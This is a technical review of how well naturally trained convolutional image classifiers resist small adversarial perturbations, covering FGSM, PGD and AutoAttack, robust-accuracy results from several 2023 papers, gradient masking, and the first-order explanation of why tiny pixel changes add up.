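# Robustness of naturally trained CNNs to small adversarial perturbations, and whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution

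## What is native robustness to adversarial attacks?

Native robustness is the resistance to small disturbances that an image classifier acquires from training on ordinary images alone. The most important disturbances here are adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Most classifiers that withstand such attacks do so because their developers trained them on attacked images, and resistance gained that way is not native. This definition comes from Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, who studied native robustness in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), for years the leading type of network for images.

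### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Research in this field often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

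A CNN turns such a list of numbers into a class label. *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, a doctoral thesis (Grabinski, 2025), describes the usual parts. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, producing a map of where a pattern such as an edge or texture occurs. A nonlinear activation function is then applied, because a stack of linear layers could learn no more than a single one. The most common activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Downsampling layers shrink the maps so that later layers draw on larger parts of the scene. Finally, a fully connected layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The prediction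 is the class with the largest number.

A loss function measures how badly the network does on a labelled image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the number that the softmax assigns to the correct class. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same method to change the image, by holding the weights fixed, computing the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

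In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to find barely perceptible changes that made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They named the altered images adversarial examples and showed that networks with a different design or different training images also misclassified many of them.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

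Let *f* be a network with weights θ, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. In the notation of Lukasik and colleagues, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x';\theta),\,y), \qquad B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \lVert x-x'\rVert_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The set B, a ball of radius ε around the original image, contains every image that the attacker may submit, and ε is the attack's budget. The attack succeeds if the network mislabels the image that the search returns, and the network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under attack. (Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it.) Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so every practical attack is an approximate search. A failed search therefore does not prove that the ball is free of adversarial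 examples, and a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one.

The subscript *p* specifies how to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a bound on it doesn't limit how many numbers change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares, so under a fixed bound, an attacker who alters one pixel a lot must alter the others less.

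An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 therefore lets each value change by one step, the smallest change the file can record, so a red value of 120 may become 119 or 121. At 8/255, the same value may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. These small changes add up across an image. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 1/255, the ℓ2 length of the total change is about 0.22, and at 8/255 it is about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change every value by a little over two steps or a single value by half its range.

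The bottom of this scale matters because resisting a perturbation of 1/255 is about the least one could ask of a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer over a difference that the format would discard. A budget of 1/255 is right at that limit.

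### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

If the loss is roughly linear near *x*, each pixel value contributes to it independently. The loss then rises most within an ℓ∞ budget when every value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on an example image with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. The method needs only one gradient, but if the loss curves within the ball, a single straight step can miss adversarial examples.

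Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t};\theta),y))\big).$$

The projection Π moves any point outside the ball back to it. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search from a random point inside the ball. For a handful of images, they restarted it 100,000 times, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

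PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns nearly all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but only 40.22% under a mix of stronger attacks. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made PGD far more effective against it. In such cases, which researchers call gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

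Croce and Hein address the step-size problem with Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Their standard test, AutoAttack, runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss and once on a ratio of differences between class scores that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For 48 of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13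 of them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then set up a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare robust models. It also invites attacks tailored to individual defences, since some models might have adapted to AutoAttack itself. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to budgets of this size, arguing that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Much of the literature nonetheless reports robustness at these large budgets, where attacks on networks without special training usually succeed easily.

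### Adversarial training and its price

The standard defence is to train on attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this with a slow optimiser, and FGSM made it practical: Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and generated the latter afresh as the network changed. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form, as a problem with two nested parts:

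$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack from before, with δ as the change to the image. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low after the attack. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. If the inner loss were small everywhere, no permitted change could fool the network. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so real networks don't have that guarantee.

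Robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained on FGSM images resisted only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and had no resistance to PGD. For CIFAR-10, they therefore trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, in addition to the pass that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. PGD training also requires a bigger network, because small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image.

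Accuracy on clean images suffers too. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with natural training, that is, training on ordinary images only. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. In the experiments of Lukasik and colleagues, who trained with FGSM at 8/255, the loss was larger: a small residual network, ResNet-20, fell from 91.29% to 73.73% on clean images, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact modern design, from 90.38% to 63.00%. EfficientNet-B0 also lost almost eleven points on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with noise, blur, compression and other everyday damage. (The two residual networks in the same experiment barely moved on that test, so this last cost is not universal.)

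### What the definition of native robustness covers

Because of costs like these, Lukasik and colleagues treat adversarial training as one ingredient among several. They also object that it tends to overfit. A network becomes good at resisting the attack it trained on, but its developers can hardly foresee which attack will come next. Lukasik and colleagues first want a network that learns robust behaviour directly from conventional training data.

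They say a network with such behaviour should not be easily fooled by an attack with a very small budget, even though it has never seen an attack in training. It should also cope with mild common corruptions (the everyday damage just mentioned) and decide more by an object's shape than by its texture, as people do. Researchers test this preference for shape with "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

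The definition contains no numbers, but the experiments in the same paper suggest how small "very small" is. To attack networks trained without adversarial examples, Lukasik and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the budget is 16/255. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after much larger changes. There is also no accuracy above which a network counts as natively robust, so the term is best read as a matter of degree, useful for comparing naturally trained networks. It covers resistance to attacks, tolerance of blur and a preference for shape, which do not necessarily rise together. The adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0, for example, became more resistant to attacks but less tolerant of blur. Only resistance to attacks is at issue here. Grabinski, whose doctoral advisers Margret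 and Janis Keuper are co-authors of the 2023 paper, uses the term similarly, for gains that come from a change to the network's design and need no attacks in training.

Lukasik and colleagues caution against expecting a natively robust network to match, on any particular kind of robustness, a network trained specifically for that kind. As an illustration, they write that "adversarial samples remain out-of-domain samples for such natively robust models." Out-of-domain, or more commonly out-of-distribution, means not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. They add that adversarial training should still help natively robust networks.

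The first qualification is about quantity, which can be measured by choosing a perturbation budget, running AutoAttack, and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. The second, that adversarial examples are out-of-distribution, is about what kind of input they are, which robust accuracy does not measure. Lukasik and colleagues state it in passing and do not test it. The idea is an old one, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as inputs "unlikely to occur naturally". It is almost trivially true if "out-of-distribution" only means absent from training, since natural training by definition includes no attacks, but under other definitions it is a substantial claim that could be false.

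The two questions are related. If adversarial examples lie outside anything that ordinary images could teach a network about, we would expect even the best native robustness to be low. If the natural distribution could have produced some of them, a network that learned that distribution better should classify those correctly without training on attacks. But answering one question does not settle the other. A network might correctly classify every image within 1/255 of its test set even though no camera would have taken most of those images, and the same network might misclassify an ordinary, unmodified photograph.

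## How well do naturally trained CNNs resist small-budget attacks?

Naturally trained CNNs resist small-budget attacks poorly, and on ImageNet they hardly resist them at all. To get baselines for their own method, Lukasik and colleagues trained several standard CNNs on ordinary images and attacked them with FGSM, 40-step PGD, and AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 (16/255 for MNIST). The table below gives the results for the unmodified networks in percent. The ImageNet figures come from one training run each, and the others are means over five runs. The last column is AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that survived the attack.

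| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (16/255) | ResNet-20 | 99.68 | 89.74 | 45.37 | 8.92 | 9 |
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 96.31 | 83.84 | 79.94 | 69.81 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.29 | 50.49 | 30.92 | 10.78 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 94.29 | 59.58 | 53.04 | 37.49 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B0 | 90.38 | 53.55 | 54.05 | 45.51 | 50 |
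| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 60.41 | 14.36 | 5.45 | 1.17 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-9 | 75.80 | 30.41 | 24.12 | 10.13 | 13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-9 | 53.20 | 17.79 | 16.76 | 9.57 | 18 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 75.44 | 16.89 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.32 | 35.53 | 3.93 | 0 | 0 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. ResNet-9 has fewer layers than ResNet-20 but is the larger network. For ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues left AutoAttack out of their results table and reported that robust accuracy was 0% even at this small budget.

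### Differences between datasets

Robustness varies widely between datasets. Under attack, ResNet-20 kept 69.81% accuracy on SVHN, 10.78% on CIFAR-10 and 1.17% on CIFAR-100, although all three use 32 by 32 pixel images and the optimiser settings were the same. The number of classes may explain part of the drop on CIFAR-100, since a network with 100 possible answers has more wrong ones close by. It can't explain the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Perhaps digits are easier to defend because they differ in a few large strokes, while cats and dogs differ in finer ways. The experiment doesn't test this.

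Image size doesn't explain the differences on its own either. Lukasik and colleagues cropped Tiny-ImageNet images to 56 by 56 pixels, which is about three times as many pixels as a CIFAR-100 image has, and Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes. Yet a larger share of ResNet-9's correct answers survived the attack on Tiny-ImageNet (18%) than on CIFAR-100 (13%). The training crops also differed, so this is not a clean comparison.

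Results on full-size ImageNet are worse, and they don't depend on which research group did the measuring. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, attacked five networks at 1/255 using the trained weights that come with PyTorch, a standard software library:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 21.20 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 36.00 | 0.07 |
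| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 38.66 | 0.04 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 37.74 | 0.28 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 | 14.29 | 0.00 |

If the test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ResNet-50's score of 0.07% amounts to 35 images. Clean accuracy doesn't predict these scores. ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but scored slightly lower under attack, although the difference is only about 15 images. Grabinski and colleagues' pooling method helps a little, but none of their modified networks scored above 1.32%.

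These figures are all from 2023 and describe small and medium-sized CNNs. The newest design, ConvNeXt, is from 2022, so the figures may not apply to later CNNs.

### Differences between architectures

On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 was more than four times as accurate as ResNet-20 under AutoAttack, despite being slightly less accurate on clean images. Chance variation between training runs can't explain this gap, because the standard deviations were only 1.92 and 0.33 percentage points. But Lukasik and colleagues also trained the networks differently, using stochastic gradient descent at an initial learning rate of 0.01 for the ResNets and AdamW at 0.0001 for EfficientNet-B0. The architecture, the optimiser or the learning rate might have affected robustness.

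Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, removed this confound by testing networks that had all been trained in the same way. The networks come from NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue for research on automated network design. They share an overall layout and differ only in the cell, a small block that each network repeats many times. A cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations: a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, average pooling, a plain copy of its input, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks. Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

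The best network in the catalogue kept 54.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under APGD with a budget of 1/255. Searching for high clean accuracy alone would be unlikely to find it. Jung and colleagues ran four standard architecture search methods to maximize clean accuracy, and the networks these methods chose averaged between 17.84% and 18.74% under the same attack.

Robustness varies even among networks of the same size, so size doesn't explain the differences. Jung and colleagues compared the 408 networks that have exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no 1 by 1 convolutions in each cell, and therefore equal numbers of weights. The networks' accuracy, averaged over the attacks, ranged from about 20% to about 40%. In most of the 20 most robust networks, the convolutions follow one another, and none of the 20 has a convolution running straight from the cell's input to its output. Jung and colleagues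 suggest that stacking convolutions may improve robustness, but they present this as a first observation and did not test why it would.

The 54.02% is the best APGD score in the catalogue, but the clean accuracy reported alongside it is the best clean score and may belong to another network. The network with the best APGD score may therefore be much less accurate on clean images. The score also comes from APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone, and the full AutoAttack could only have lowered it. Even so, the gap between 18% and 54% is large enough that architecture may have a large effect on robustness.

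### How much the verdict depends on the attack

The same ResNet-20, on the same CIFAR-10 images and at the same budget, scored 50.49% under FGSM, 30.92% under PGD and 10.78% under AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore overstate the network's robustness. It would be even more misleading on ImageNet, where ConvNeXt-Tiny kept more than a third of its accuracy under FGSM and none under AutoAttack. So even within 1/255 of an image, the loss is curved enough that FGSM's single step misses many adversarial examples.

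FGSM overstates the robustness of all the networks, and it ranks them too poorly to be much more than a quick first filter. Jung and colleagues also ran their search methods with FGSM accuracy at 1/255 as the target. The most successful method found networks that averaged 69.10% accuracy under FGSM, almost equal to the best possible 69.24%, but only 23.18% under APGD. That is better than the 18.74% that the same method reached by searching on clean accuracy, but less than half of the best architecture's accuracy under APGD.

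PGD is more reliable, but its settings matter. On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 kept slightly more accuracy under 40 steps of PGD (54.05%) than under the single step of FGSM (53.55%). The difference is well within the variation between runs, but the longer search should have been clearly stronger. The default step size is a possible cause. Both groups ran PGD with Foolbox, an attack library whose default step is one thirtieth of the budget ε (0.01/0.3). Forty such steps cover 1.33ε. That is enough to get from the original image to the edge of the ball, but crossing the whole ball takes 2ε. If the search starts from a random point, as PGD usually does, about a third of the pixel values start too far away to reach the edge that the gradient points to, whereas FGSM moves every value all the way to the edge.

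### Gradient masking and how to detect it

A weak attack overstates the robustness of any network. Gradient masking has the same effect, but its cause lies in the network rather than in the attack. The usual way to detect masking is to compare attacks whose order of strength we know in advance:

- An attack that takes many steps should find at least as many adversarial examples as an attack that takes one.
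- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If random search succeeds where gradients fail, the gradients are misleading.
- Accuracy should collapse as the budget grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat a constant guess, which on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time.
- Rescaling the class scores, as Croce and Hein did, shouldn't change the attack's success much.

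The NAS-Bench-201 networks pass the second check. Those chosen for clean accuracy kept an accuracy of about 69% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and about 18% under APGD, which does, so using their gradients clearly made the attack more effective. ResNet-20 passes the first check easily.

A network can pass one of these checks and still not be robust. In another experiment, Lukasik and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on FGSM images at a budget of 8/255, so this network was not naturally trained. It kept 52.77% accuracy under 40-step PGD and satisfied the rule that more steps should do more damage, but it kept 0.00% under AutoAttack. Grabinski and colleagues call the collapse of FGSM-trained networks under stronger attacks catastrophic overfitting, which 40-step PGD failed to reveal here.

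No set of checks can prove that masking is absent, because measured accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy. This uncertainty matters much more for high scores than for the baselines in the first table, where it mostly doesn't matter because AutoAttack scores such as 1.17% and 0% are already at or near zero.

### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

A robust accuracy at 1/255 is one point on a curve, and a little algebra shows what the whole curve measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the margin of an image, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network is right when the margin is positive. For a small change δ,

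$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+g\cdot\delta,$$

where *g* is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. As with FGSM, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, here against the sign of *g*. It lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values in *g*. The answer flips once ε exceeds

$$r(x)\approx\frac{m(x)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert_1}.$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the size of the smallest change that fools the network on image *x*. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have *r*(*x*) larger than ε. If the small values of *r* are spread fairly evenly, the error at first grows linearly with the budget. It then levels off because fewer correctly classified images are left to attack.

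The approximation treats the network as linear near the image, so it should work best at small budgets. Jung and colleagues' results fit this. For every network in the catalogue, they computed the overall size of the gradients of the class scores (the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian matrix) and checked whether networks with smaller gradients were more robust. The ranking by gradient size agreed well with the ranking under FGSM, and with the rankings under the other attacks at small budgets. At larger budgets the agreement broke down, especially for APGD. The results were similar for a measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix.

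FAB and the original search by Szegedy and colleagues estimate *r*(*x*) directly. Reporting its median over the test images avoids having to choose a budget. We can partly infer the medians from the first table if we count images that the network misclassifies without any attack as needing no change. All three CIFAR-10 baselines scored below 50% under AutoAttack with a budget of one step per colour value, so their medians are at most one step. For ResNet-20 on SVHN, the median is probably above one step, though this is less certain because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. On ImageNet, nearly every image can be successfully attacked within one step.

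A budget of 1/255 is too large for comparing naturally trained ImageNet networks, because almost all of them have accuracy close to zero and differ by only a few dozen images out of 50,000. The median size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction, or accuracy at a budget below 1/255, would separate them better.

### An unexplained baseline of 72.49%

Grabinski and colleagues report baselines that don't fit the other published ones. They report that an unmodified, naturally trained ResNet-18 kept 72.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under APGD, and their other three baselines were about as high. The table compares these baselines with networks from the other two papers.

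| Source | Network | Clean | FGSM | Strongest attack reported | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabinski and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.03 | 78.62 | 72.49 (APGD) | none |
| Grabinski and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 94.33 | 77.92 | 69.36 (APGD) | none |
| Grabinski and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 92.91 | 79.74 | 68.75 (APGD) | none |
| Grabinski and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | 94.72 | 80.04 | 75.55 (APGD) | none |
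| Lukasik and colleagues | ResNet-9 | 94.29 | 59.58 | 37.49 (AutoAttack) | 1/255 |
| Jung and colleagues | best in the catalogue for each attack | – | 69.24 | 54.02 (APGD) | 1/255 |

If the budget were 1/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 would be 18 points more robust than the best of the catalogue's 6,466 architectures. The catalogue's networks are small and the training settings differed, so this is possible, but it would be a remarkable result, and the paper doesn't present it as one.

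A smaller attack budget is the most obvious explanation for these numbers. The 2023 version of the paper gives a budget of 1/255 for its ImageNet results and 8/255 for its results with adversarial training, but none for this experiment. ResNet-9 lost 56.8 points at 1/255, and ResNet-18 lost 20.5. If such losses grow in proportion to the budget, ResNet-18's loss corresponds to a little over a third of 1/255, or less if the growth has begun to level off by 1/255. The budget can also shrink by accident. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, about a quarter of the full range, before passing them to the network. An attack that applies its 1/255 after this division changes the actual pixels by only about a quarter of that amount. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened.

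The norm is also slightly uncertain. For APGD, the paper cites a later article by Croce and Hein about ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to an image. The ImageNet experiment cites the same article, but an ℓ1 budget of 1/255 allows a total change of only one step in one colour value, which could hardly have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.07%. The citation is therefore probably a mistake, at least for ImageNet.

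Another difference is label smoothing. Lukasik and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. Grabinski and colleagues used a smoothing factor of 0.1, which sets the training target to about 0.91 for the correct class and about 0.01 for each of the other nine. Raising the correct class's probability above that target does not reduce the loss.

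Label smoothing makes one kind of gradient masking less likely, the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found in overconfident networks. When the correct class has a probability of 0.91, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is −0.09, which is far too large in magnitude to count as vanishing. By this reasoning, label smoothing should help the attacker.

However, smoothing could make gradient-based attacks miss nearby adversarial examples. It trains the network to give the correct class the same moderate lead on every training image, a score difference of about ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5. The network can do this with scores that stay nearly constant around each image and change abruptly further out. The gradient at the image would then be small and might point in a useless direction, even with adversarial examples just outside the flat region. A useless direction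 would weaken FGSM and APGD, but a small gradient wouldn't, because they use only its sign.

The ImageNet results are weak evidence that label smoothing doesn't stop a strong attack. Lukasik and colleagues trained both of their ImageNet networks with the default settings for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which include label smoothing at the same factor of 0.1. AutoAttack still reduced both networks to 0% accuracy. But every naturally trained network fails on ImageNet, so these results can't show how much robustness smoothing would add on CIFAR-10.

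The pattern of the scores is also inconclusive. In the four baselines, the gap between FGSM and APGD is only 4 to 11 points, compared with 22 points between FGSM and AutoAttack for ResNet-9. We would expect a small gap if the budget was tiny, because the loss is then nearly linear within the ball and one step works almost as well as many. We would also expect one if masking hindered both attacks equally. And EfficientNet-B0 has a gap of only 8 points at a stated budget of 1/255.

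The discrepancy remains unexplained, although a smaller budget seems a likelier cause than label smoothing. Running AutoAttack on the same networks at a stated 1/255 would probably resolve it, since the suite includes one attack with a different loss and one without gradients. Grabinski and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and the revised version may state the budget. Until the discrepancy is resolved, 72.49% can't serve as evidence of what a naturally trained CNN achieves at 1/255. The experiment's comparisons between networks with and without the new pooling are less affected, because both presumably faced the same attack.

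### What rounding to 8 bits changes

An 8-bit image file can't store a change of a quarter of a step. At a budget of 1/255, each colour value in a file has at most three options (two if it is 0 or 255). That still allows up to 3³⁰⁷² versions of a CIFAR-10 image, about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, which is too many to check individually.

PGD and AutoAttack search over real numbers without this restriction. They may change a red value from 120 to 120.4, which becomes 120 again when the image is saved. Rounding can shift each value by up to half a step. That is a sixteenth of an 8/255 budget, which probably matters little, but half of a 1/255 budget. At any budget below 0.5/255, rounding restores the original image exactly. The accuracies that Jung and colleagues measured at 0.1/255 therefore describe the network as a mathematical function. An attacker could use such small perturbations only by feeding numbers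 directly into the network instead of using an ordinary image file.

Image files store pixel values in whole steps, so they can hold only a small subset of the images in the perturbation ball. A network's true robust accuracy on files is therefore at least as high as on the full ball. Running AutoAttack and rounding the results would not be a fair way to measure it, because an attacker who knew about the rounding would search among whole steps from the start.

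A network's accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 1/255 is an upper bound on its robustness to attacks restricted to 8-bit image files. At this budget, FGSM moves each value by exactly one 8-bit step, or leaves it alone if the gradient is zero or the value is already at the end of its range. If the original came from an 8-bit file, the attacked image therefore fits in one too. The bound is 50.49% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 36.00% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 14.29% for MobileNet-v2. True robustness is probably well below these figures, because FGSM tests only one of the available files for each image.

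## Why do small perturbations fool naturally trained CNNs?

Small perturbations fool naturally trained CNNs because an image consists of thousands of numbers and the attacker chooses which way each one moves. One such change has a tiny effect, but thousands of well-chosen changes add up. It is harder to explain why ordinary training leaves a network's gradients large enough for these changes to alter its prediction. The theorems on that question mostly concern networks much simpler than the CNNs people use.

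### How tiny changes add up

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the *d* values of an image. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the FGSM step makes every term of this sum as large as possible. It raises the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i| = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 .$$

The same reasoning gives ε‖*g*‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, where the best change points straight along the gradient.

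Suppose every entry of the loss gradient is 0.1 or −0.1 for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing a single value by 1/255 raises the loss by at most 0.0004, but changing all 3,072 values by that amount in the right directions raises it by 1.2. With cross-entropy loss, this reduces the probability of the correct class by a factor of about 3.3, for example from 0.9 to 0.27.

If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.02. In this example, an attack changes the loss √*d* times as much as random noise of the same size, which is a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail against an attack that changes each pixel no more than the noise does.

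Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how much of the vulnerability this approximation explains. They trained CNNs with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at different strengths. They then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than 1/255. When they plotted vulnerability against average gradient size, the networks fell close to a single curve, regardless of how they were trained.

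Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples. Large gradients probably aren't the only cause, because AutoAttack, which can follow the curvature of the loss, fooled ResNet-20 far more often than FGSM did.

### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a linear model to predict that the attack's effect would grow in proportion to *d*, because more input values give the attacker more terms to add up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this ignores how a network's weights are set. At the start of training, standard methods draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps the size of its output stable. A neuron connected to all *d* pixel values therefore has weights of typical size 1/√*d*. An attack adds up *d* contributions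 of about ε/√*d*, for a total of about ε√*d*.

An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. By this argument, the gradient entries in the example above would be seven times smaller for the ImageNet crop, shrinking from 0.1 to about 0.014, but the attack would increase the loss seven times as much, by 8.4 instead of 1.2.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds at the start of training for any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations. A pixel's effect on the output is a sum over all the paths through the network from the pixel to the output. Adding inputs to a neuron creates more paths but also makes the initial weights smaller, and the two effects cancel. The gradient's ℓ2 length therefore doesn't depend on the architecture or the image size. If the gradient has *d* entries of similar size and a fixed ℓ2 length,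 each entry is roughly proportional to 1/√*d*, so the sum of their absolute values grows with √*d*.

To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar CNNs at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew with √*d*, and so did the networks' vulnerability to perturbations of up to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit step. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same.

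The enlarged images contain no new information, so the task doesn't require this loss of robustness. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then apply a classifier for small images. Averaging changes of at most ε gives a change of at most ε, so this network would be exactly as robust as the small-image classifier. Natural training evidently didn't produce such a network. PGD training came closer, and with enough of it, robustness no longer depended on image size.

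This experiment supports Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who attribute the vulnerability to the classifier rather than the data. Other researchers had derived that vulnerability depends on input dimension by assuming that the data are spread evenly over the input space. Real images aren't, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises.

There are several objections to making image size the main explanation:

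- The proof covers only untrained networks, since training destroys the independence between weights that it assumes. The evidence for trained networks is experimental.
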